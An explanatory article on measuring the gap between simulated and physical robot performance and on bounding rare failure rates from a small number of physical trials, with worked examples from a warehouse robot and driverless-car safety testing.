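# Measuring the gap between simulation and reality with few physical trials

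## What is the gap between simulation and reality, and what would it take to measure it?

Engineers test robots, self-driving cars and other controlled machines far more often in simulation than in the physical world. A simulated run takes a little computing time, and thousands can run in parallel. A physical run requires an operator, a cleared floor and a working machine, and occasionally it breaks the machine or hurts someone. But every simulator simplifies. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines the reality gap as the difference between the simulated and real environments. It distinguishes this from the performance gap, the difference between how well a given control program does in simulation and on hardware.

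The gap between a simulator and the real world can differ a lot in size from the performance gap it causes. If the simulated floor is grey and the real one is green, the mismatch does not affect a control program that ignores floor colour. But if the simulator has a single wrong number for the friction of a wet floor, a machine that stops safely in simulation may collide in reality. Aljalbout and colleagues consider a perfect replica of the world neither achievable nor necessary. A tester needs to know the size of the performance gap for the machine at hand, and simulated runs alone cannot measure it.

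### A warehouse robot

A wheeled robot carries bins through a warehouse where people also walk, and it must not hit them. Its *policy*, which control engineers also call a controller, is the program that chooses its actions from what it senses. Many times a second, the policy takes in camera images and distance readings and outputs a speed and a steering angle. A *simulator* is a program that predicts what the robot and its surroundings will do. Engineers write it from the equations of physics or train it on recorded data. In a simulated run, the simulator computes what the cameras would show, the policy returns an action, and the simulator moves the robot and the people forward by a fraction of a second. This repeats until the bin arrives or something goes wrong. A *physical trial* is one run of the same policy on the real robot, with a recorded outcome. A padded dummy can stand in for the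 person where a collision is possible.

Suppose the robot's makers can run a million simulations and about 300 physical trials. Three hundred is a lot by research standards. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual number at 20 to 40.

The robot will meet some situations every hour, such as an empty aisle, and others perhaps once a year, such as a worker stepping backwards from behind a pallet. The *operating distribution* is the whole range of situations the robot meets in use, each with its probability. The makers also have to define a failure, which here is any contact between the moving robot and a person. The *failure probability* is the chance that one run, drawn from the operating distribution, ends in such a contact. It depends on both the robot and the warehouse, so moving the robot to a busier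 building changes it even if the robot's program stays the same.

### Where simulated and physical runs part

Aljalbout and colleagues list many sources of mismatch, including even the drop in a battery's voltage under load. Five are directly relevant to a robot that works among people.

Most accounts of the gap start with contact and friction. Real materials deform under pressure and real friction varies with speed, while simulators use simpler contact rules to run fast. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, a 2025 work on walking robots, adds that most static simulation models neglect changes in friction from wear, moisture and surface texture. Such a model would miss the change in the warehouse robot's braking distance when the floor is wet from mopping. These errors can be worse than noise, because a policy trained in a simulator can learn to exploit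 them. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, ran nine navigation programs both in a scanned lab and in its simulated replica. A robot that touched a wall slid along it in the simulator but stopped in the real lab. Some programs had learned to use the sliding to cut corners through space no real robot could cross.

Sensing is hard to simulate accurately. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. The institute drove three car models at 25 mph towards a dummy crossing a dark or dimly lit road. Two of the cars did not slow at all when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs, arranged like those on road workers' clothing. The third avoided a collision in all but one run of the whole study. These were physical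 tests, but they show what a simulator of the warehouse would have to reproduce, since warehouse workers also wear reflective strips. The institute could not tell why the strips confounded the two systems, and an engineer who does not know the cause cannot be sure of having modelled it. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* summarises later night-time tests in which the effect of high-visibility clothing ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

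Many simulators are built without the delay that a policy's computation causes on a real robot. Their physics advances only after the policy returns an action, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains, so the simulated world stands still while the policy computes. A real robot moving at 2 metres per second travels 20 centimetres during a 100-millisecond computation. In *VLALagBench*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) added delays of that size to a simulator and had a robot arm handle slowly moving objects. Success fell from 71.5% to 40.5% on one task, but only from 86.5% to 74.0% on another. Delay also hurts performance on real hardware. The robot in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) moved smoothly with about 40 milliseconds between sensing and acting, including about 5 for the policy's computation.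 When the researchers lengthened that computation to 60 milliseconds, the robot jittered and did much worse.

People are the part of a warehouse that physics is least able to predict. Simulated pedestrians commonly follow a fixed rule for avoiding collisions. *HEIGHT* (2024), which presents a program for steering robots through crowds, reports that real pedestrians were more cautious near a robot than such a rule implies, so its simulated pedestrians keep a larger distance. *PopNavShift* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests how much such settings matter by comparing three robot controllers in the same simulated encounters, with and without time pressure on the same 202 simulated pedestrians. Adding time pressure flipped 8.6% of the pairwise orderings when controllers were ranked by the robot's travel time, and 22.4% when they were ranked by how long pedestrians were held up. A language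 model supplied the pedestrians' responses, so these figures are no guide to how real people in a hurry behave, but they do show that a single assumption about simulated pedestrians can change which controller ranks higher.

The last source of the gap is situations that nobody thought to model. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) describes one from December 2023, when a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an angle, because the software mispredicted how the pickup would move. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. A subtler case followed two years later, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars already treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and that they crossed more than 7,000 of them that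 day. But the cars occasionally requested confirmation first, and with so many lights out at once, the requests piled up and waiting cars added to the jams. Simulating one car at one dark light, however many times, would not have produced that backlog.

The combined effect of these errors can be larger than the sum of their separate effects. Liu and Thapa Magar (2026), in *When Delay Meets Drift*, tested two of them, separately and together, in 4,000 simulated runs of a robot arm. Under the normal camera view, a delay of 400 milliseconds raised the share of runs with a safety violation (a hard press on something, or a bystander object knocked aside) from 4.5% to 8.0%. Rotating the camera by 60 degrees, with no delay, raised it to 21.5%. Adding the two increases to the 4.5% baseline predicts 25% for both changes together, but the actual share was 58.5%. This is one policy on one set of tasks,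 but Liu and Thapa Magar offer a general explanation, which is that each disturbance uses up part of a safety margin and harm begins only when the margin is gone.

### Four kinds of prediction

"Is the simulator accurate?" has no single answer, because testers want at least four different things from simulators.

A simulator can predict a *trajectory*, which is where the robot will be at each moment. Testers can check this by recording the commands from a physical trial, replaying them in the simulator, and averaging the squared distance between the simulated and real states over the run. A simulator can also predict an *average score*, such as the share of bins that arrive on time, or the *ranking* of several policies, which is all a team needs to pick the best of five candidates to ship. The warehouse's safety officer wants it to predict the *probability of a rare failure*.

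A simulator can match the real robot's trajectory closely and still predict the wrong outcome. Suppose the real robot stops 3 centimetres later than the simulated one, which most engineers would call close agreement. If a worker's foot is 2 centimetres beyond the simulated stopping point, the simulated run is a near miss and the real run is a collision. The replay test also uses recorded commands, which bypass the policy's sensing, so a simulator with badly wrong camera images can pass it. A simulator can also get every path wrong but the average score right if its errors cancel.

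A simulator can rank policies correctly even when its estimates of their success rates are wrong. If it overestimates every policy by 20 percentage points, the ranking is still perfect. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) ran five policies on a low-cost robot arm and in its simulated twin. The two rankings matched exactly, although the simulator overestimated every policy's success rate, by 9 to 31 points. Small errors can also change the ranking when policies perform similarly. If two policies truly succeed 91% and 92% of the time, one-point errors in opposite directions are enough to swap them. *RoboDojo* (2026) tested policies in simulation and on hardware, and several ranked differently in the two.

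Rare failures are the worst case. Suppose a simulator gives the right outcome in 999 of every 1,000 runs. Any success rate it predicts is off by at most a tenth of a percentage point, which is excellent for most purposes. But if the real robot hits someone in 1 run out of 1,000, and those are the runs the simulator gets wrong, it predicts no collisions at all. The rarer a failure is, the smaller the fraction of runs the simulator has to get wrong to miss it entirely, and a good average score gives almost no information about those runs.

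### Why more simulated runs do not help

Two different things can make an estimate wrong. *Variance* measures how much the estimate would scatter if someone repeated the whole exercise with fresh runs. *Bias* is the distance between the true value and the average of all those repetitions. Write *p* for the robot's physical failure probability and *q* for its failure probability inside the simulator. If the makers carry out *N* independent simulated runs and take the share that end in a collision, written *q̂*, as their estimate of *p*, its expected squared error is

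$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat q - p)^2\right] = (q-p)^2 + \frac{q(1-q)}{N}$$

The first term is the bias, squared. The second is the variance. *N* appears only in the second.

In this example, the robot's true probability of hitting someone during a run is 1% in reality and 0.2% in the simulator, where the floor is always dry and the policy's computation takes no time. A real warehouse would not tolerate either rate, but these figures keep the arithmetic short. The spread given below is the standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from their average.

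| Runs | Collisions expected | Spread of the estimate | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 simulated | 2 | 0.14 points | −0.8 points |
| 100,000 simulated | 200 | 0.014 points | −0.8 points |
| 1,000,000 simulated | 2,000 | 0.0045 points | −0.8 points |
| 300 physical | 3 | 0.57 points | none |

Running a thousand times as many simulations makes the estimate about thirty times steadier, but it remains five times too low. Even with a million simulated runs, the estimate is off by 0.8 points. The physical trials scatter widely, but their typical error is smaller, at 0.57 points. About 155 physical trials would be enough to match the typical error of the million simulated runs.

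The makers cannot detect the bias from simulated runs alone, because 2,000 collisions in a million runs look the same whether the physical rate is 0.2%, 1% or 5%. They have to compare physical outcomes with simulated ones, ideally in *paired trials*, where they run the same situation (the same aisle, load, starting point and dummy's path) both physically and in simulation. Without pairing, one side could get harder situations by chance, and the difference could be mistaken for a simulator error. Unpaired collision counts still provide some information. If the simulator were right, 300 physical trials would produce 0.6 collisions on average, and three or more only about 2% of the time. Three collisions would therefore be fair evidence that the simulator underestimates the collision rate, but would give a poor estimate of by how much.

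### What a confidence bound says

When trials are few, an estimate such as 1%, from 3 collisions in 300 trials, doesn't show how far off it might be. An *upper confidence bound* is computed from the trials by a method whose result falls below the true failure probability at most a stated share of the time, here 5%. For 3 collisions in 300 physical trials, the bound is about 2.6%.

The 5% is the method's long-run error rate. If many teams each tested a robot and computed its bound this way, at most about one in twenty would get a bound lower than their robot's true failure probability. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that this robot, with its three collisions, has a failure probability under 2.6%. That chance would also depend on what the makers knew about the robot beforehand, which the calculation doesn't use. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values,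 confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the guarantee applies to a long sequence of intervals, not to any single one. People with statistical training often miss this. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 surveys covering more than 15,000 students, researchers and professionals, and found that a common error was reading a confidence interval as a range that probably holds the true value.

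For a safety claim, though, forgetting the guarantee's conditions is the more serious mistake. Greenland and colleagues limit the guarantee to valid applications, those in which every assumption behind the calculation holds. One assumption is that the makers drew their 300 situations from the operating distribution. If they ran the trials in a tidy test hall, the bound applies only to tidy test halls.

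The same formula can be applied to simulated runs. A hundred runs will usually contain no collisions, which gives an upper bound of 3.0%, above the physical rate of 1%. A thousand runs with the expected two collisions give a bound of 0.63%, and a million with the expected two thousand give 0.21%. These are all valid bounds on *q*, the simulator's own failure rate, but the million-run figure is almost always wrong as a bound on *p*, whatever confidence level the makers state.

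## How many physical trials does it take to bound a failure rate?

A bound on the warehouse robot's failure probability has to come from the 300 physical trials. Even if none of them ends in a collision, that would not show that the robot never hits people, because a robot that hits someone in 1 run out of 1,000 has about a 74% chance of getting through all 300 without a collision.

### When no trial fails

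Suppose a robot fails each trial with probability *p* and the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds of another. Then all *n* trials end safely with probability $(1-p)^n$. For 300 trials, this is 22% when *p* is 0.5%, 4.9% when *p* is 1%, and 0.2% when *p* is 2%. So 300 trials without a failure are strong evidence against a failure rate of 2%, but are consistent with a rate of 0.5%.

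A tester who accepts a 5% risk of error can exclude any failure probability $p_0$ for which

$$(1-p_0)^n \le 0.05, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p_0)}$$

Solving the formula for the failure probability gives the 95% upper confidence bound after *n* trials without a failure, $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. For 300 trials, the bound is 0.99%. If the true failure probability is above the bound, the robot has at most a 5% chance of completing all 300 trials without a failure, so the chance of reporting a bound that is too low is at most 5%.

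The number of trials is about $3/p_0$, because the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small $p_0$, the logarithm of $1-p_0$ is close to $-p_0$. The bound is therefore about $3/n$, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. The rule is best known in medicine, where *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons and credits a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. A surgeon who has seen no case of some complication in 300 operations can be 95% confident that its chance is at most about 1%.

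| Failure probability to exclude | Clean trials needed at 95% | Clean trials needed at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

Cutting the risk of error from 5% to 1% takes about 50% more trials, but bounding a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many. If one trial takes five minutes, including the time to put the dummy back, 299 trials take about 25 hours and 2,995 take about 250. Three million would take 28 years of round-the-clock testing.

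If none of the makers' 300 trials fails, they are just enough to rule out a 1% failure probability. But if the robot makes 200 runs a day, a 1% failure rate means two collisions a day. A warehouse would want a rate closer to one in a million, which at the same pace is about one collision every 14 years. The 1% bound from the physical trials is ten thousand times higher than that rate.

A bound is also a poor forecast because it is deliberately cautious. A manager who treated the 1% bound from 300 collision-free trials as the robot's actual collision rate would expect 100 collisions in the next 10,000 runs. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that such caution can do harm when the bound is used in later predictions and decisions. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes a similar problem in drug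 regulation, where guidance has companies use the rule of three to assign a frequency to some side effects first found after a drug goes on sale. This can make a side effect look more common than it is.

Winkler and colleagues favour a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible failure rates that expresses what the makers knew before testing, and updates it with the results. When there are no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior. After 300 clean trials, one standard prior for expressing ignorance, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, gives an average failure probability of 0.33%, while another, the Jeffreys prior, gives 0.17%. Winkler and colleagues prefer a prior built on real knowledge, which for the robot might be the record of an earlier model with the same brakes. That seems right for planning, but in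 a safety case a sceptical inspector would dispute the prior, and the confidence bound doesn't need one.

### When some trials fail

Suppose one of the 300 trials ends in a collision. The same reasoning still works, with "no failures" replaced by "this many failures or fewer". For *k* failures in *n* trials, the upper bound is the value of $p_U$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

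The left-hand side is the probability that a robot with failure probability $p_U$ fails *k* times or fewer. A robot with a higher failure probability would have less than a 5% chance of doing so well. $p_U$ is the *Clopper–Pearson* bound, and with *k* = 0 it reduces to the formula for clean trials. Any statistics package will solve the equation.

| Collisions in 300 trials | Observed rate | Upper bound |
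|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.99% |
| 1 | 0.33% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.67% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |

A single collision raises the bound from just under 1% to 1.6%. To keep the bound below 1% with one collision, the makers would need to plan 473 trials from the start.

The Clopper–Pearson method is conservative, so its bound is wrong at most 5% of the time and often much less. Because collisions come in whole numbers, the lowest possible bound from 300 trials is 0.99%, and the bound is never wrong for a robot whose true failure probability is below that.

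The simpler formula many people learn first, the observed rate plus or minus a multiple of its estimated spread, is unreliable for rare failures. With no failures, the estimated spread is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point and a robot with no failures in 20 trials appears to be perfect. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends the Clopper–Pearson interval or the closely related Wilson interval whenever the success rate is near 0 or 100%.

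### Failures per hour or per mile

The makers can count delivery runs because each has a beginning and an end, but continuous operation has no such natural unit. Safety engineers usually state its failures per hour or per mile. The same calculation works if we divide the operating time *T* into very many short slices, each with the same tiny chance of a failure. The number of failures then follows a *Poisson distribution* with mean $\lambda T$, where $\lambda$ is the failure rate. The chance of no failures is $e^{-\lambda T}$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound of $3.0/T$ on $\lambda$, which is the rule of three with hours in place of trials.

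The 3.0 becomes 4.74 with one failure, 6.30 with two, and 7.75 with three. If the robot works for 2,000 hours and touches a person once, the upper bound on the contact rate is 4.74 divided by 2,000, or about one contact every 420 hours.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four levels by how rarely they must fail. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, calculates how much failure-free operation it would take to demonstrate each level. For functions that act only on demand, such as an emergency stop, level 2 allows fewer than one failure in 100 demands. Demonstrating this at 95% confidence takes 300 demands without a failure, which a manufacturer could manage. For functions that run continuously, such as steering around people, level 3 allows fewer than one failure in 10 million hours,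 and demonstrating this takes 30 million failure-free hours. Running day and night, one robot would need about 3,400 years, and a thousand robots would need more than three. Targets for critical aircraft functions are a hundred times stricter.

### A safe robot can fail the test

The 5% limits only the chance of approving a robot that fails in 1% of runs or more. The test can also reject a robot that is well within the limit. Suppose the makers must show a failure probability below 1% and choose the shortest possible test, 299 trials with no collisions allowed. A robot with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, fails the test 78% of the time. One with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, still fails the test 26% of the time.

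To have an 80% chance of passing a test that allows no failures, a robot needs a true failure probability about one-thirteenth of the limit. This ratio follows from the probability of completing every trial without a failure, and it holds for any limit.

Longer tests that allow a few collisions are less likely to fail a good robot. All three tests in this table support the claim that the failure probability is below 1%, with the same 5% risk of error.

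| Collisions allowed | Trials | Pass rate if true rate is 1% | Pass rate if true rate is 0.5% | Pass rate if true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 5% | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 5% | 39% | 97% |

With 300 trials, the makers only have enough for the test that allows no collisions. They have to choose the test before they start. If they plan 299 trials and add more after a collision, the robot gets extra chances to pass, and the chance of passing a robot that collides too often is no longer limited to 5%.

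If the makers suspect that the robot's true failure rate is around 0.5%, a 299-trial test would probably waste 25 hours. They would do better to improve the robot first, or to aim for a weaker claim that the robot has a good chance of meeting.

### What robotics labs usually run

Badithela and colleagues say that 20 to 40 trials is usual in robotics, but that seems high for a single task. In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) reviewed 13 prominent papers on robots that follow written instructions and found that 10 to 20 trials per condition was most common. None of the 13 reported a confidence interval. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, Abuelsamen (2026) surveyed 113 methods for controlling robot hands. Of the 89 papers that tested on a real robot, 19 never gave the number of trials. Among the papers that gave a number per task or condition, the median was 15 and the most common value was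 10.

After 20 successes in 20 trials, the upper bound on the failure probability is 13.9%, or about one run in seven. After 40 successes in 40 trials, it is 7.2%. If one of 20 trials fails, which a paper would report as a 95% success rate, the bound is 21.6%, so the data can't rule out a failure rate of one in five.

Published bounds for the same result can differ slightly, usually because they use different conventions. *Physical AI* gives a success rate of at least 83.2% for 20 successes in 20 trials, so the failure rate could be as high as 16.8%. That figure comes from a *two-sided* interval, which splits the 5% risk of error equally between overestimating and underestimating the rate. For a safety claim, only underestimating the failure rate matters, so the whole 5% can go to that side, which lowers the bound to 13.9%.

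Middling success rates are even less certain than perfect ones. For an observed success rate of 70%, Arkhangelskiy calculates a 95% interval of 40% to 89% from 10 trials and 48% to 86% from 20. *RoboLab* (2026), a set of simulated tasks for testing robot policies, recommends at least 100 runs of each task to reduce the uncertainty to about ±10 percentage points.

Comparing two policies takes even more trials, because both estimates are uncertain. *Physical AI* reports that it takes about 356 trials per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 60% success rate and a 70% one. Abuelsamen finds that with 20 trials each, even two policies that score 20 points apart are not statistically distinguishable. Some published rankings of robot policies are therefore probably due to chance.

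These small samples are less of a problem for testing whether a new method works at all, which is the aim of many of the papers. A robot hand that picks up a pair of scissors 20 times out of 20 can clearly pick up scissors, but those 20 trials are not enough to show that it is reliable.

### Driverless cars and 275 million miles

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research organisation RAND. In it, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Their benchmark was the record of human drivers in 2013, when 32,719 people died on American roads over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

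"Driving to Safety" starts with the most favourable case, in which the cars kill nobody during the test. If each mile counts as a trial, the zero-failure formula requires 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that the death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would need 12.5 years. No fleet was that large in 2016, though driverless fleets have since exceeded that size. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, which would still require about 64 million miles.

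At the time, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles without a death. By the rule of three, that record could not rule out a death rate up to about 210 times that of human drivers.

The 275 million miles are a minimum, and even a fleet safer than human drivers would need some luck to pass with so few. At the human rate, about three people would die over that distance. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have a 22% chance of completing it without a death, and a fleet ten times as safe would have a 74% chance. The odds are the same for the warehouse robot's 299-trial test, because both tests use the zero-failure formula.

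Kalra and Paddock then dropped the assumption of a perfect record and asked how many miles it would take to *estimate* the death rate to within 20%. The estimate's relative precision depends only on the number of deaths observed. At 95% confidence, a precision of 20% requires $(1.96/0.2)^2$, or about 96, deaths, where 1.96 is the number of standard deviations on each side of a two-sided 95% interval. If the cars are about as safe as human drivers, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles. The same formula applies to the warehouse. To estimate a collision rate of 0.1% to within 20%, the makers would need about 96 collisions, which would take about 96,000 trials.

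Showing that the cars are *better* than human drivers takes longer still. Suppose their true death rate, $\lambda_1$, is 20% below the human rate, $\lambda_0$. The miles required are

$$n = \lambda_1\left(\frac{1.645 + z}{\lambda_0 - \lambda_1}\right)^2$$

The 1.645 comes from the 5% risk of wrongly declaring the cars safer. The value of *z* depends on how often the tester wants the test to succeed when the cars are safer. With *z* = 0, the required distance is 5 billion miles, but the test succeeds only half the time. For an 80% chance of success, *z* is 0.842 and the required distance is 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the fleet of 100. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the cars about 99. Chance moves a count of 99 up or down by about 10, so the gap of 25 deaths is just large enough to detect reliably. If the cars were only 5% safer, the required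 distance would rise to 215 billion miles.

Less serious events are more frequent and so need fewer miles. The times below are again for 100 cars driving without a break.

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no events | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
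| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20% below the human one, 80% chance of success | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

Most of Kalra and Paddock's simplifications make the task look easier than it is. They treat the human death rate as a known, fixed number, although it had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 and could keep falling while the test runs. Drivers also fail to report many injuries and crashes, which makes the benchmarks for those less certain. The human death rate includes motorcycles, whose rate is about 20 times the average, so leaving them out would lower the benchmark and lengthen the test.

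Kalra and Paddock note that fewer miles might be enough if regulators would accept cars that are at most slightly worse than human drivers, and the cars are in fact better. They also point out that a test can do harm by failing safe cars, because people keep dying in crashes that those cars would have avoided.

They conclude that test-driving alone cannot establish a driverless car's death rate before public use, and the arithmetic supports this for any fleet of the size they considered. A developer can collect enough miles only by selling rides before it has the evidence, with the public on board. In testimony to the US Congress titled *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, Kalra (2017) suggested a compromise for cars that need exemptions from federal safety standards. Regulators would first allow a small number onto the roads, and would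 raise the cap only after those cars had been shown to be safe in use.

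## What must be true of the trials for the bound to hold?

After 300 trials without a collision, the upper bound on the warehouse robot's failure probability is 0.99%, but only if the trials are independent and come from the operating distribution. The deployed robot must also be the one the makers tested, and they must have noticed every collision. Real tests fall short of all these conditions to some degree, usually in ways that make the bound too low.

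### Runs that fail together

Suppose the makers split their 300 trials into 30 sessions of 10. If the floor is damp one morning, or someone has knocked the front camera, all ten runs in that session are riskier than usual. Statisticians call a group of related trials a *cluster*. Trials can cluster by day, building, object, operator or robot. In *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), which tested robot arms on real hardware, one station's front camera was misaligned for every policy except one, and some objects wore down during testing.

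The *within-cluster correlation*, *r*, is 0 if runs in the same session are unrelated and 1 if they always end the same way. When failures are rare, *r* is close to the chance that a run fails, given that another run in its session has failed. With *r* = 0.5 and ten runs in a session, a failed run shares its session with 4.5 other failures on average. Failures therefore come in batches of about 5.5, and the 300 trials offer 5.5 times fewer separate chances of seeing one. For *n* trials in clusters of *m*, the *effective sample size* is approximately

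$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

| Correlation within a session | Effective trials out of 300 | Upper bound with no collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.05 | 207 | 1.4% |
| 0.2 | 107 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most correlations in practice between 0 and 0.20. Robot tests can be much worse. In *RoboChallenge*, Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) describe a service that tests other researchers' policies on real robot arms. In their experience, the measured success rate can range from 0% to 100% even with the same props, task and policy.

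The makers cannot estimate *r* from collision-free trials, because every session has the same result. *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017) addresses the same problem in American health surveys. When a survey finds no cases of something, its effective sample size is undefined. Under the paper's rules, analysts then use the full sample size, and a reviewer checks the estimate. For a safety claim, using the full sample size means assuming *r* = 0, the most favourable value in the table.

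A safer choice is to count sessions. Thirty sessions without a collision put an upper bound of 9.5% on the chance that a session contains one. The same bound holds for a single run, because a collision in any run is also a collision in its session. This method requires independent sessions but no value for *r*. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a set of simulated factory tasks, similarly offers the option of treating a long run, rather than each job in it, as the statistical unit when each job starts from the state the previous one left. The makers could also estimate *r* from something that varies in every run, such as the robot's closest distance to the dummy, but they would have to assume that collisions cluster in the same way.

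Clustering can also extend beyond a session. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which each result depends on the one before. If *p* is the failure probability and *λ* is the chance that one failure is followed by another, the probability of *n* clean trials is

$$(1-p)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)\,p}{1-p}\right)^{n-1}$$

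A robot with a 1% failure probability has a 4.9% chance of completing 300 independent trials without a failure. If half of all failures are immediately followed by another, the chance rises to 22%, and if nine in ten are, it rises to 73%. At *λ* = 1, every trial has the same outcome as the first, so the chance is 99% for a test of any length and further trials add no information.

Spreading the trials over more sessions lowers the bound. With *r* still at 0.5, 100 sessions of three runs are equivalent to 150 independent trials, and the bound falls to 2.0%, but this requires setting up 70 more sessions. Spreading trials over several robots helps for the same reason. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) notes that even robots of the same model differ in hardware and calibration, and tested each policy 60 times on each of two robots. If runs on the same robot had a correlation of only 0.05,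 those 120 trials would be equivalent to about 30 independent ones.

### Situations the trials leave out

Let *u* be the share of real situations that belong to kinds the makers never tested, and let *b* be the upper bound from their trials, which applies to the other kinds. The overall failure probability is an average over both groups:

$$p = (1-u)\,p_{\text{tested}} + u\,p_{\text{untested}} \;\le\; (1-u)\,b + u$$

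The last step replaces the unknown failure probability in untested situations with 1, because no trial has ruled out that the robot fails in all of them. If *b* is 1% and *u* is 2%, the bound is 2.98%, about three times the figure from the trials. More trials of the same kinds reduce *b* but do not change *u*, so the bound cannot fall below 2%. To claim a failure rate of one in a million with this bound, the makers would have to show that untested situations make up less than a millionth of the robot's work.

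They can watch the warehouse to estimate *u* without risking a collision. Suppose they list the kinds of situation they have tested, then check 3,000 randomly chosen stretches of warehouse footage and find nothing outside the list. If they allow a 2.5% risk of error for the footage and 2.5% for the 300 trials, *u* is at most 0.12%, *b* is 1.2%, and the combined bound is 1.3%. This takes only some hours of video, but footage from June won't show situations that arise only in winter, such as people wearing heavy coats, so the bound may not hold then.

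Even for situations on the list, the person who sets up a trial can skew the results. Yakefu and colleagues compared three types of tester. Those who had built the policy being tested got better results because they had noticed where the robot tended to succeed and placed the objects there, though the placement looked random. Newcomers who had only read the instructions got unstable results. In the procedure the service adopted, the tester moves the objects until the live camera view matches a stored reference image. This gave more repeatable results than even experienced testers had produced, but the success rate it measures is for a fixed set of reference scenes, which may not resemble the robot's later work.

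### Allowing for a known amount of mismatch

Sometimes the makers have tested every kind of situation, but in the wrong proportions. If they can put an upper limit on the mismatch, they can widen the bound to cover it.

One measure of mismatch is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference in any event's probability between two distributions. If wet floors make up 12% of the robot's work but 10% of its trials, and everything else matches, the distance is 2 percentage points. A collision is also an event, so its probability can be at most the distance *d* higher in use than in the trials, and the bound becomes *b* + *d*. If the makers are instead confident that no situation is more than *L* times as common in use as in the trials, which statisticians call a *bounded likelihood ratio*, the failure probability can be at most *L* times as high in use, and the bound becomes *Lb*.

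| What the makers can show | Upper bound | After 300 clean trials | After 30,000 clean trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials match use exactly | *b* | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 2% of real situations are of untested kinds | (1 − *u*)*b* + *u* | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Total variation distance is at most 2% | *b* + *d* | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| No situation is over 3 times as common in use | *Lb* | 3.0% | 0.03% |

After 300 trials, the three allowances raise the bound by about the same amount. After 30,000, a 2% distance makes the bound 200 times higher, while the likelihood ratio still only triples it. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) notes that, in general, the more precise a bound is, the more sensitive it is to a shift between test and use. The likelihood ratio is the better tool for rare failures, but it is harder to justify, since *L* is infinite if even one kind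 of situation occurs in use but never in the trials.

A shift from the test conditions matters only if it affects failures. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives the example of a robot that starts farther from obstacles than it did in testing. This change can leave the robot's pattern of errors, and therefore the guarantee, largely the same.

The makers also need a value for *d* or *L*, but they never see the full operating distribution. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) compares test scenarios with records of real driving, by categories such as weather and road type, and reports the degree of match as a range because the records are incomplete. Such a comparison covers only the chosen categories, so a test programme could match the warehouse perfectly on lighting and load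 and still contain too few people in reflective clothing.

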